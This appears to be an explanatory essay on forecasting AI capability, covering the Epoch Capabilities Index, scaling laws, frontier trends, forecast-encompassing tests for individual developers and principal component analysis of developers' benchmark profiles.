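# Whether forecasts for individual AI developers add information beyond the industry trend

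## Benchmarks, training compute and the industry trend

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, build the most capable general-purpose AI models, and each releases a new one every few months. Researchers compare these models by their scores on standard tests. When they plot the best scores against release dates, the points lie close to a rising straight line, and the leading companies' scores tend to rise together. Forecasters can therefore easily predict the next model's score by extending the line. It is much less clear how much the prediction improves when they also consider which company is building the model.

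A forecaster in early July 2026 might know that a leading AI developer will release a model on 9 July, but not which developer. She measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that the research organisation Epoch AI estimates from many tests. Extending the industry trend to that date gives her a forecast of about 163. Learning the developer's name might change her central estimate or narrow the range around it, or do neither. Two leading developers released models that day, and Epoch AI puts OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 161.1 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 at 154.3. The difference of 6.7 points equals almost six months of progress at the industry's current pace, so in hindsight the name mattered a good deal. But the name would have helped her only if she had some reason to expect the difference before the release, such as the companies' earlier models or the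 number of chips each one owned.

### Benchmarks and log-odds

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a few hundred science questions or a collection of software bugs to repair. The score is usually the percentage of tasks that the model gets right. Each benchmark is informative only for a while, because early models fail nearly all of it and later models solve nearly all of it, and in both cases it is impossible to tell a good model from a slightly better one. Models often solve nearly all of a leading benchmark within two years of its release, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and human researchers checked.

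Percentages also distort comparisons before a benchmark runs out. Going from 50% to 60% and going from 89% to 99% are both gains of ten points, yet the first model has removed a fifth of its errors and the second has removed ten in every eleven. Researchers correct for this with log-odds, the logarithm of a score divided by its shortfall from 100%:

log-odds = ln(score / (1 − score))

Raising a score from 50% to 60% raises its log-odds from 0 to 0.41. A model that starts at 90% (log-odds 2.20) gains the same 0.41 by reaching about 93%. However, log-odds also magnify chance differences near the ends of the scale. On a test of a hundred questions, one more right answer raises the log-odds by 0.04 if the model was at 50% and by 0.70 if it was at 1%, so a lucky guess on a very hard benchmark can look like a large improvement.

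### One scale from an incomplete table

Log-odds make scores on a single benchmark easier to compare. They do nothing about the fact that no benchmark covers the whole period, or that most models have scores on only some of the tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with both problems by adapting item response theory, a branch of statistics that examiners use to compare pupils who answered different questions. The theory treats the ability of each pupil and the difficulty of each question as unknowns on the same scale and estimates them together. Ho and colleagues put AI models in the place of pupils and whole benchmarks in the place of questions:

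score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which is steep when its tasks are about equally hard. The S-shaped logistic function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 100%. It is the inverse of log-odds, so the log-odds of the score equal α × (C − D), a straight line in C. A model whose capability matches the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

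A toy example with three models shows how this links tests that have little in common. Suppose both benchmarks have a slope of 1. Model A scores 50% on an easy benchmark whose difficulty we set at 0, so A's capability is 0. Model B scores 88% on the same benchmark, which is a log-odds of 2, so its capability is 2. B also scores 50% on a hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty must be 2. Model C has only one score, 73% on the hard benchmark, which is a log-odds of 1 and puts its capability at 3. A and C share no benchmark, but B has scores on both, so we can place A and C on the same scale, three units apart.

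The real table held 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which filled about a fifth of its cells. No set of capabilities, difficulties and slopes reproduces all these overlapping scores exactly, so the researchers used a computer to search for the set with the smallest total squared error. They excluded models with three or fewer scores because those models share too few benchmarks with the others.

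Benchmark scores determine only the differences between models, so someone has to choose a zero and a unit for the capability scale. Adding ten to every capability and every difficulty leaves each predicted score unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues set the scale using one old benchmark, WinoGrande. The ECI applies their method to data that Epoch keeps up to date, but sets the scale using two models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic, June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (OpenAI, August 2025) at 150. A score of 155 therefore means nothing on its own, as Epoch AI explains, but a ten-point gap is meant to be equally large anywhere on the scale. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon that the evaluation organisation METR measures (the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half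 the time).

Epoch estimates all the values jointly, so each new batch of results can slightly shift the scores of old models, even those with no new data. Anyone who records a prediction in ECI points should also record which edition of the index will be used to judge it.

Ho and colleagues describe each model with a single number, a deliberate simplification that works fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predicted scores account for an average of 81% of the variation in the actual scores. This falls to 71% when the threshold is lowered to 25 scores. Some of the remaining variation is noise, and some arises because developers are good at different things.

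### Training compute and scaling laws

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer uses to train a model. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 10¹⁵ operations a second get through about 8.6 × 10²⁵ of them in a hundred days. A scaling law is an empirical regularity that connects a model's performance with the resources that went into training it, compute above all. In the form that Ho and colleagues use, capability rises with the logarithm of compute:

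C = k × ln(F) + b

F is the training compute and k is the gain in capability per unit of ln(F). The term b stands for everything that increases the capability obtained from a given amount of compute, such as better algorithms. Because capability rises with the logarithm of compute, multiplying compute by a given factor always adds the same amount of capability. Going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ operations adds as much as going from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, although the second step takes ten times as much additional compute.

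k is hard to estimate because compute and algorithms have improved together across the industry, so a plot of capability against compute mixes their effects. Ho and colleagues therefore compared models within families that share a training recipe but differ in scale. They had enough data for three families, all from Meta (LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models each), and found an average k of 0.168. At that value, ten times the compute adds 0.168 × ln(10), or about 0.39 units, on the paper's scale. Judging by the two anchor models, one unit equals roughly 24 ECI points, so a tenfold increase in compute adds about 9 points.

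That figure is very uncertain. The three families give values of k from 0.12 to 0.20, the researchers could not explain why LLaMA 3.1 came out so low, and all twelve models are old and come from one developer. This also makes it harder to tell what drives the industry's progress. The frontier, meaning the best result any developer has reached by a given date, rose by 0.55 units of capability a year in the paper's data. Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms alone would have added about 0.3 units a year with compute held fixed, but their range runs from 0.1 to 0.5. Compute growth could therefore account for most of the frontier's rise or very little of it. The term *common trend* covers the movement in capability that the leading developers share, whatever causes it, and compute growth is one possible cause.

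### How fast the frontier moves

The index is calculated without release dates or compute, so the straight line is a finding about the models rather than a product of the method. In Epoch's analysis of data from 1 September 2026, the ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini. These were the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in a long chain of written steps before they answer. Epoch's line for the best non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, rises by only 6 points a year. There is also a jump of nearly five points between the two lines when reasoning models appeared.

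Older estimates are close to the current one. Epoch AI earlier found about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, and its *Machine Learning Trends* dashboard gave 15.5 points a year in December 2025, with a 90% interval from 13 to 18. The estimates start from different dates and use different sets of models, so a difference of a point or so matters little. The width of the interval matters more, because uncertainty about the slope alone gives a one-year forecast a five-point range, nearly as large as the gap between OpenAI and Meta on 9 July.

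Epoch's researchers have tested in two ways whether the slope really changed or the apparent bend is just noise. In the Rosetta Stone paper, they fitted two straight segments to the frontier and let the computer choose the date of the break. It chose April 2024, with a slope of 0.352 units a year before and 0.689 after. The ratio, 1.95, fell just short of the factor of two that they had set as their threshold for an acceleration. They also ran the procedure on simulated data with no acceleration, and it reported one in 38% of cases on average, so the method can flag a possible change but cannot establish one.

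The later test is stronger. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight candidate curves, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date, by how well they predicted data they had not been fitted to. It fitted each curve to the models released up to some date, measured its errors on those released in the following six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. It used four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools. The first three accelerated, and across them, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. WeirdML showed no acceleration.

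Epoch separated reasoning models from other models retrospectively, so the result still involves some hindsight. Several other accelerating curves performed nearly as well, so the exact shape of the acceleration is uncertain. The measures that sped up focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and developers can train on the results. The speed-up is well supported for that kind of work, but applying it to tasks that are harder to check is an extrapolation.

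A change in the industry trend can also look like one company's success. On 17 December 2024, OpenAI's o1 was more than eight points above the trend line for non-reasoning models. A forecaster who knew only that line could have attributed the whole excess to OpenAI. Other developers soon had reasoning models too, and the excess turned out to reflect largely an industry-wide change.

### The frontier, the next model and the ranking

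Forecasts about AI companies get muddled when people switch between three targets: the industry frontier, one developer's next model, and the ranking of developers.

The industry frontier tracks the best model, whichever company developed it. Epoch's line for the frontier is at 168.0 for 12 November 2026, with a 90% interval from 164.5 to 174.1 for a model that sets a new record around then. The record moves in steps. In mid-November 2025 it was nearly four points below the line that Epoch has since fitted, because it had changed little since GPT-5 in August. GPT-5.2 Pro had brought it back to the line by 11 December. Of the 13 record-setting models behind the line, ten are OpenAI's, two are Google DeepMind's and one is Anthropic's. The line is therefore a good guide to the frontier but an imperfect stand-in for the common trend, since it would partly reflect any lasting lead at OpenAI.

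For one developer's next model, the frontier line is a biased starting point. It runs through record holders, which means that most other models fall below it by construction, and a shortfall of a few points is no evidence that a company is in trouble. The forecaster also has to fix which model she means. OpenAI released three versions of GPT-5.6 on the same day in July:

| Developer | Model | Release (2026) | ECI | 90% interval | Distance from the frontier line |
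|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | 161.1 | 158.7–164.4 | −2.1 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Terra | 9 July | 158.9 | 156.4–161.4 | −4.3 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Luna | 9 July | 156.2 | 153.8–158.6 | −6.9 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | 9 July | 154.3 | 152.1–156.6 | −8.8 |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | 8 July | 153.9 | 152.4–155.9 | −9.2 |

The spread among OpenAI's own releases is 4.9 points, compared with a 6.7-point gap between its best model and Meta's. A forecaster who doesn't specify whether "OpenAI's next model" means the flagship could be off by 4.9 points even after judging the company correctly.

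The common trend does not affect the ranking of developers, because it cancels when subtracting one company's score from another's on the same date. If a forecaster sets the trend four points too high, her forecasts for two companies both miss by four points, but she may still rank them correctly. If she instead gets the trend exactly right but overrates one company by a point and a half, her error is very small for a frontier forecast, whose interval is almost ten points wide. She will still name the wrong leader if that company is actually a point behind the other.

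The top models often have very similar scores. In the 1 September data, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro 161.7, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 161.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 161.1, each with an uncertainty of about three points either way. A good record of predicting the frontier is therefore weak evidence of skill at predicting which developer will lead.

The order also depends on the benchmark. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that in November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took first place from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another composite of benchmarks. Scores that circulate at a launch call for some caution because developers can pick flattering ones, a risk that Epoch AI tries to limit by using its own test runs and independent leaderboards. Even so, the launch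 scores in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* did not all favour Anthropic. On FrontierSWE v2, a software-engineering benchmark, Fable 5.2 led with 69.9%, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 65.5% and Gemini 4 Carbon with 61.2%. On AutomationBench, which tests business workflows, Gemini had 53.9%, Fable 51.4% and Astra 41.4%. Each model placed differently on the two tests, so a forecast of who will be ahead next spring can be scored only if it specifies a benchmark.

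## When a forecast for one developer adds information

The disputed claim is that a forecaster who already has a good forecast of the common trend will make smaller errors if she also uses a forecast for one developer. Once scores are known, hardly anyone disputes that developers differ, as OpenAI and Meta did on 9 July 2026.

To make the claim testable, call the common forecast c, the developer forecast d and the eventual score y. The developer forecast adds information if

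expected squared error of the best forecast from c and d < expected squared error of the best forecast from c alone

for models that nobody had seen when the forecasts came out. "Best forecast" allows the forecaster to correct known faults, so if c has always been two points too high she may subtract two points first. "Expected" refers to an average over many releases, since an analyst who names one surprise winner may just have been lucky. The condition does not require d to be accurate on its own. A developer forecast can have larger errors than the trend line and still help, because it may be right about something the line leaves out.

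### Offset, sensitivity and passing deviation

A simple model separates the ways in which a developer can differ from the industry:

y(j,t) = a(j) + b(j) × f(t) + u(j,t)

Here y(j,t) is the score of the flagship model that developer j releases at time t, and f(t) is the common trend. Both are measured in points from the trend's level on a chosen start date. The developer offset, a(j), is a lasting gap. The sensitivity, b(j), is the number of points the developer gains when the common trend gains one. Finally, u(j,t) is a temporary deviation caused, for example, by an unusually successful training run or a delayed release. As with the capability scale, the zero and the unit are conventions, and the natural choice makes the average offset 0 and the average sensitivity 1 among the leading developers.

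Economists call this a factor model. Pitarakis (2023) simulated data of almost the same form in *Direct Multi-Step Forecast based Comparison of Nested Models via an Encompassing Test*. The hundreds of simulated series share one factor, respond to it to different degrees, and have their own deviations, which fade over time.

The offset is the easiest term to use. If a developer's models usually score four points below the trend, the forecaster subtracts four points, whether the next model is three months or three years away. The effect of sensitivity starts small and grows over time. When the common trend rises by 14 points a year, a developer with a sensitivity of 1.1 gains 15.4, so it gains 1.4 points relative to the trend after one year and 2.8 after two. Over a short record, such a gain is very hard to distinguish from a lasting offset or a run of good luck.

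The value of the passing deviation depends on its persistence, written ρ. If ρ is 0.7 per half-year, a developer that is four points above its usual position today will on average be 2.8 points above it in six months and about two points above it in a year. The full forecast for a date h half-years ahead is therefore

a(j) + b(j) × (forecast of f) + ρʰ × u(j,t)

Measurement error lowers the persistence that a forecaster can observe. If lucky test results raise a model's score by two points, that error does not carry over to its successor's score.

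### What today's deviation is worth

To see how much these terms can matter, suppose a six-month forecast of the common trend typically misses by 2 points, and developers are typically 3 points above or below the trend. Persistence is 0.7 per half-year. For simplicity, every developer has an offset of 0 and a sensitivity of 1, and the errors are independent, so their squares add.

A forecaster who ignores the developer has a typical error of √(2² + 3²), or 3.6 points. If she knows today's deviation, she can predict part of the deviation six months from now. The part she cannot predict has a typical size of 3 × √(1 − 0.7²), or 2.1 points, so her total error falls by almost a fifth, to √(2² + 2.1²), or 2.9 points.

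The benefit nearly vanishes at two years. Persistence falls to 0.7⁴, or 0.24, after four half-years, so a four-point lead today adds only about one point to the forecast. If the typical error of the trend forecast has grown to 6 points by then, knowing today's deviation lowers the total error only from 6.71 to 6.67 points.

| Target | Horizon | Typical error without today's deviations | Typical error with them |
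|---|---|---|---|
| One developer's score | 6 months | 3.61 | 2.93 |
| One developer's score | 2 years | 6.71 | 6.67 |
| Gap between two developers | 6 months | 4.24 | 3.03 |
| Gap between two developers | 2 years | 4.24 | 4.12 |

The last two rows leave out the trend error, which does not affect the gap between two developers. Today's deviations are therefore more useful for predicting a ranking than a score, and at six months they remove more than a quarter of the error in the predicted gap. At two years, they hardly help with either. They become less useful mainly because they fade, although for scores the growing trend error also contributes. Even if the trend error had stayed at 2 points, knowing today's deviation would have reduced the two-year error in a score by only 2%.

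The results depend heavily on the assumed persistence. If persistence were 0.9 per half-year, the six-month error would fall to 2.4 points, but at 0.3 it would fall only to 3.5. If the three-point gaps were lasting and the forecaster knew them exactly, her two-year error would fall from 6.7 to 6.0. So two people who agree about how far apart the developers are today can still disagree about whether developer forecasts are worth making, if they expect the gaps to last for different lengths of time.

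### Testing whether the developer forecast keeps its weight

In practice, nobody knows the persistence in advance, so the forecaster has to judge from past forecasts and results. Economists faced the same problem in the 1980s, when several firms and universities published competing forecasts of the same national statistics, and they developed the forecast-encompassing test to solve it. One forecast encompasses another if it already contains all the other's useful information. As Pitarakis puts it, the best combination of the two then gives the encompassed forecast a weight of zero.

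An early version comes from Chong and Hendry (1986), in *Econometric Evaluation of Linear Macro-Economic Models*. The Economics Network's *Forecast encompassing tests as a means of forecast comparison*, a teaching guide, explains the reasoning. The error of a forecast is whatever that forecast failed to capture. If the developer forecast can predict the errors of the common forecast, it must contain something that the common forecast lacks:

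y − c = λ × d + remaining error

A λ clearly different from zero means that the common forecast does not encompass the developer forecast.

Fair and Shiller (1990), in *Comparing Information in Forecasts from Econometric Models*, put both forecasts into one regression, which they ran on the growth of US output:

actual change = α + β × (change forecast by c) + γ × (change forecast by d) + error

If γ is zero, the developer forecast adds nothing to the common one. If β and γ both differ from zero, each forecast contains information the other lacks. If both are zero, neither improves on the average past change. The regression uses changes rather than levels because AI scores, like national output, keep rising, so almost any upward-sloping forecast would seem to fit the levels well.

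Some economists require the two weights to add up to one and leave out the constant α. Fair and Shiller (1988), in *The Informational Content of Ex Ante Forecasts*, argue against both restrictions. Two worthless forecasts should both get a weight of zero, which is impossible if the weights must sum to one. Without a constant, worthless forecasts can also get nonzero weights merely because they help the regression match the average change.

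Freely estimated weights can be negative or greater than 1, however. Suppose an analyst has good reason to expect a company to land 3 points above a trend forecast of 160, but she is cautious and publishes 161. If she always reports only a third of the deviation she expects, the regression will give her forecast a weight of 3 and the trend forecast a weight of −2. The combination is 3 × 161 − 2 × 160 = 163, which is what she expected. The negative weight corrects for her caution and does not mean that the trend forecast is misleading. Fair and Shiller use the same arithmetic to explain why two commercial forecasts received negative weights when combined with a survey of economists.

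The survey forecast output one quarter ahead better than every rival, but its respondents answered in the middle of the quarter, while the other forecasters had finished near the start. A developer forecast written in June has the same advantage over a trend line fitted in March. It could be given weight because it is newer, even if it contains nothing specific to the developer, so a fair test needs forecasts with the same cut-off date. The test also has to cover each horizon separately, because at four quarters the survey was no longer dominant and two of its rivals contained information that it lacked.

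Both forecasts must use only data from before the period they predict. Otherwise, as Fair and Shiller explain in *Econometric Modeling as Information Aggregation* (1987), a model with as many parameters as data points could fit the past perfectly, and the regression would give it full weight even if it were useless for forecasting. They also show that errors in estimating a model pull its weight towards zero. A developer forecast that uses the right information can therefore do badly in the test if there were too few releases to estimate its model well.

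The usual formulas for the uncertainty around the weights treat the forecasts as given, although the forecasts are themselves estimated from limited data. *Encompassing Tests When No Model Is Encompassing* (West, 2000) examines this problem in the common situation where both forecasts contribute something. In tests on new data, the usual formulas produce confidence intervals that are too narrow, and the problem gets worse as the number of forecasts being tested grows relative to the data used to estimate them.

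The answer may also differ within a group. Pitarakis applied his version of the test to inflation in 23 countries from 1970 to 2023, asking whether average inflation across the group improved one-year forecasts based on each country's own past. Adding the average reduced the typical error for 16 countries, including by 20% for Italy, but increased it by 10% for the United States and 32% for Japan. Pitarakis started with each country's history and added the group average, whereas the question here is whether a developer's own record adds information to the industry trend. His results still suggest that a test that pools all AI developers could miss one or two whose own records are unusually informative.

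The same approach also works for yes-or-no events, such as whether a model crosses a danger threshold by a given date. *At-Risk Transformation for U.S. Recession Prediction* (2026) tested whether established recession forecasts added anything to the paper's new ones. It used a probit regression, which turns a weighted sum of the forecasts into a probability. *Forecast Encompassing Tests for the Expected Shortfall* (2019) extended encompassing tests to forecasts of the average loss in the worst cases.

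### Why the more accurate forecast does not settle it

A more familiar way to compare two forecasts is to see which has smaller errors. Diebold and Mariano published the standard test in 1995. For each outcome, the researcher subtracts one forecast's squared error from the other's, then divides the average difference by its standard error to see whether chance could explain the difference. The review *Forecasting* (2020) notes that this test makes very few assumptions and works with other measures of error. Encompassing tests assume a little more but may be preferable in some settings.

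The Diebold–Mariano test compares the accuracy of two forecasts, but a forecaster who can use both needs to know whether combining them reduces the error. Suppose an analyst knows exactly how far a company will be from the trend but is bad at predicting the trend itself, with a typical error of 4 points. The common forecast in the earlier example has a typical error of 3.6 points for one developer's score at six months, so the analyst's forecast is less accurate. If their errors are independent, though, a forecast that gives the analyst a weight of 0.45 and the common forecast 0.55 has a typical error of 2.7 points, a quarter less than the common forecast alone.

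A less accurate forecast can also add nothing to a more accurate one. In an Economics Network example with 112 quarters of artificial data, one forecast has a mean squared error of 8.81 and the other 0.17. In the joint regression, the better forecast gets a weight of 0.85 and the worse one gets 0.01, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The mean squared errors alone would not have shown whether the worse forecast was redundant. Ericsson (1991), in *Parameter Constancy, Mean Square Forecast Errors, and Measuring Forecast Performance*, also concludes that a low mean squared error is necessary for a good forecast but not sufficient.

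The comparison is harder still when the developer forecast consists of the common trend plus an estimated offset. Statisticians call such models nested, because the developer model becomes the trend model when the offset is set to zero. If the true offset is zero, the two forecasts become identical as data accumulate. Pitarakis explains that the Diebold–Mariano calculation then approaches zero divided by zero, and his method avoids this by averaging part of the data slightly differently. With limited data, the developer model should do worse if the true offset is zero, because estimating the offset adds noise. *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models* proposes subtracting that noise before comparing the errors.

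Such a correction is useful for researching whether developers really differ, but a forecaster with a deadline cannot subtract the noise from the forecast she publishes. A real difference between developers doesn't help her if she can't estimate it well enough to use.

### Explaining past gaps and predicting new ones

Researchers often report how much of the variation in past scores the common trend accounts for and how much depends on the developer. These shares depend strongly on the length of the period studied. Suppose developers typically lie 3 points from a trend that rises 14 points a year, and releases are spread evenly over time. Over three years, the trend rises 42 points and accounts for 94% of the variation in scores. Over six months, it rises only 7 points and accounts for 31%. The developers are equally far apart in both cases, so knowing a developer's current deviation from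 the trend is equally useful for forecasting its scores.

A developer's share of the variation can also be large even if it has no predictive value. If deviations from the trend did not persist, a researcher could still attribute each one to a company and perhaps find a convincing reason for it. For example, OpenAI's early start with reasoning models explains o1's high score in December 2024 well, but it was a poor reason to expect the lead to last.

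Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, describes how researchers in many sciences, including ecology, economics and epidemiology, inferred predictive power from a good fit to existing data. She also distinguishes causes that are known in time to be used in a forecast from those that are not. For example, the barrel helps explain the quality of a wine, but it can't be used in a forecast made while the grapes are still on the vine. Similarly, a training compute figure published only after an AI model's release may explain a high score very well, but a forecaster can use only what she could have known about the developer's compute beforehand.

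Leaving out a developer's offset from the industry trend can make a forecast more accurate even when the offset is real. Suppose the true offset is 1 point, the developer's individual results vary around it by 3 points, and only four releases are available. Averaging the four results estimates the offset with a typical error of 3/√4, or 1.5 points, while ignoring the offset adds an error of only 1 point. Even if the common trend is known perfectly, the total forecast error, including the 3-point variation, is 3.35 points with the estimated offset and 3.16 without it. The full estimate improves the forecast only with more than nine releases, although a forecaster with fewer could still apply part of it.

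According to Shmueli, the simpler, less truthful model tends to predict better when data are noisy, effects are small, samples are small (or the omitted factor hardly varies in them), or explanatory factors move together. Data on individual AI developers often meet several of these conditions. Each developer has released few flagship models, the models' scores are uncertain by a few points, and compute and algorithms have improved together.

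### Rankings, restated trends and a runaway leader

Some developer forecasts rank the companies correctly but are too high or too low overall. Suppose that in June 2026 an analyst had predicted 169 for OpenAI's July model and 162 for Meta's. The real scores were 161.1 and 154.3, so she was almost eight points too high on both. The industry forecast of 163 for each company had a smaller typical error, 6.3 points against her 7.8. But her seven-point gap between the companies was close to the real gap of 6.8. If a reader had centered her gap on the industry forecast, the forecasts would have been 166.5 and 159.5, with a typical error of 5.3 points. Her forecast therefore added information about both the ranking and the scores. If she is always eight points too high, the constant in the regression corrects this. If her forecasts are too high or too low by a different amount each time, the reader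 should use only her gaps.

A forecast can also have a good record without adding information. If a consultancy sells the industry trend as a forecast for Google DeepMind, that forecast will be fairly accurate whenever the trend is, but a regression cannot separate their contributions because they are perfectly correlated. Near-copies cause almost the same problem. Fair and Shiller found that two commercial forecasts of US output were so alike that neither had a clear weight when both were in the regression, although each added information to some simpler models. An unclear weight therefore does not prove that a forecast adds nothing, and a forecaster learns more from cases where the forecast differs from the trend.

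The answer is less obvious if the consultancy always subtracts four points from the industry trend to get its forecast for Meta. In a regression on Meta's models alone, the constant captures those four points. If the regression pools several developers under a single constant, the four points are attributed to the consultancy's forecast. A lasting offset counts as information beyond the industry trend by the definition used here, so the forecast adds information for a reader who knows only the trend, but not for one who already knows Meta's usual gap. A developer forecast should therefore be compared with both the common trend alone and the common trend plus each developer's average past gap. Only the second comparison tests whether the forecast adds information beyond that average gap.

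The definition breaks down if one developer is so far ahead that it sets every record. A common forecast that extends the frontier is then just a forecast for that developer, so a separate developer forecast seems to add nothing, even though the frontier depends entirely on that company. This is a practical concern because OpenAI set ten of the 13 records behind Epoch's line. Estimating the common trend from the other developers solves the problem, because the leader's advantage then appears as a separate offset or deviation. Suppose the leader is at 165 and the others are at 155, gaining 14 points a year. If the leader stopped releasing models, the frontier would stay at 165 for almost nine months while the others caught up. To forecast the industry frontier over those months, a forecaster would need to know the leader's plans more than anything about its competitors.

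## The general capability dimension and the profiles of developers

A company's models can be ahead of the industry in programming and behind it in mathematics, and a single score such as the ECI averages the two. If such differences last, knowing the developer could help a forecaster predict scores on particular benchmarks, even if it doesn't help predict the overall level. The more strongly models' scores on different benchmarks are correlated, the smaller these differences can be.

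### Principal component analysis

Researchers often study benchmark scores with principal component analysis (PCA), a method for finding the main patterns in a table of numbers. The table has a row for each AI model and a column for each benchmark. Researchers first subtract each benchmark's average from its scores and usually divide the results by the benchmark's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores are spread. After this division, a value of +1 in any column means that the model scored one standard deviation above the average for that benchmark.

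Next, she gives each benchmark a weight and adds up each model's weighted scores, which turns each row into one number. PCA uses the weights that make these numbers vary as much as possible from model to model. The squares of the weights have to add up to one, because otherwise she could increase the variation endlessly by using larger weights. The resulting combination is the first component. Each later component is the combination that varies most among those uncorrelated with all the earlier ones, until there are as many components as benchmarks. Together they account for all the variation in the table, so each has a percentage share.

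Suppose there are only two benchmarks, one for coding and one for science, with a correlation of 0.8. The first component gives both a weight of 0.71 and accounts for 90% of the variation. The second gives coding a weight of 0.71 and science −0.71, and accounts for the other 10%. A model that scores +1.5 on coding and +0.5 on science gets 1.4 on the first component and 0.7 on the second. A model with those scores swapped gets 1.4 and −0.7. The two models are equally strong overall, but one leans towards coding and the other towards science.

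With more benchmarks, the share of the first component still depends on the correlations. If K benchmarks all correlate with one another at r, then

share of the first component = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

Five benchmarks with correlations of 0.7 therefore give a first component of 76%.

PCA produces a first component even from random numbers. In a check called parallel analysis, researchers also run PCA on many random tables of the same size and keep only the components from the real data that are larger than chance would usually produce.

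### Claude at one end, GPT at the other

The best-known analysis of this kind for AI developers is Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which uses the scores behind the ECI. Epoch kept only benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. If a model had results at several reasoning settings, Epoch used its best score on each benchmark. It converted the scores to log-odds and filled in each missing score with an average from the five most similar models, weighted toward the closest.

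The first component accounted for about half of the variation. All its main weights were positive and fairly similar, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) to 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics). A model that scores high on this component is good at most things, so Epoch calls the component general capability.

The second component, which Epoch named "Claudiness", was only just larger than would be expected by chance under parallel analysis. It had positive weights on tests such as The Agent Company and OSWorld, in which a model carries out long tasks on a computer, and negative weights on tests of video, visual reasoning and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI (GPT-5, o4-mini, GPT-4o-mini and two versions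 of GPT-4o).

The second component is uncorrelated with general capability, so it shows only how a model's strengths are distributed around its own overall level. GPT-5's low position therefore does not mean that it was bad at computer tasks. Both groups of five models cover roughly the same period, from mid-2024 to mid-2025, so the component does not simply sort models by age. Anthropic's leaning therefore seems to have lasted for several releases.

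An Epoch analyst described the component as strength at computer tasks and weakness at vision and mathematics, and a colleague then recognised this as a description of Claude. The developer pattern is therefore an interpretation of past scores, and Epoch did not use it to predict new ones. Filling in missing scores may also have exaggerated the pattern. If the models most similar to a Claude model are mostly other Claude models, a trait that appears on a few tests will spread to their estimated scores on other tests.

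Smaller components can also change with the choice of models. *BenchScope* (2026) compared the components from different subsets of models on BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark. Only the first two components were reproducible across subsets, and the second separated models built specially for coding from general-purpose ones.

A different method produced a similar result for Anthropic. Ho and colleagues compared actual scores with the predictions of their single-number model. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can repair real software bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the two companies optimise for different things. Both analyses use Epoch's data, so this result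 is not fully independent of the Claudiness result.

### Why comparing models years apart inflates correlations

Epoch AI has also measured how similarly different benchmarks rank the models, using rank correlation, which is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Across a set of benchmarks in which every pair had at least five models in common, the median correlation was 0.73. Epoch's summary gives a median of 0.79 for pairs from the same category and 0.68 for pairs from different categories, as one would expect, but its methods note reverses the two figures. Either way, a mathematics benchmark and a coding benchmark rank models in much the same way.

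Some of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. METR's time-horizon data run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Almost any test would put those two in the same order, so a benchmark that covers such a long period correlates highly with others that do. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking can more easily differ from the others.

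The effect can be very large. In the earlier example, developers typically lie 3 points from a trend that rises 14 points a year. If each model's deviation on one benchmark were unrelated to its deviation on another, the two benchmarks' scores would still have a correlation of 0.94 over three years of releases, because both follow the trend. Over six months, the correlation would be 0.31. A high correlation over several years is therefore weak evidence that a developer ahead on one benchmark today is also ahead on the others.

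This matters for other published figures too. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) found a median rank correlation of 0.81 among ten benchmarks, but it had selected them because they covered many models from both before and after July 2024. Selecting them this way helped link old and new models but also made high correlations more likely.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) removed the effect of release dates from the scores of 19 models on five tests, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. For each test, the paper fitted a straight line to the scores over time and kept each model's distance from the line. This reduced the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%. All ten pairs of tests were still positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.71.

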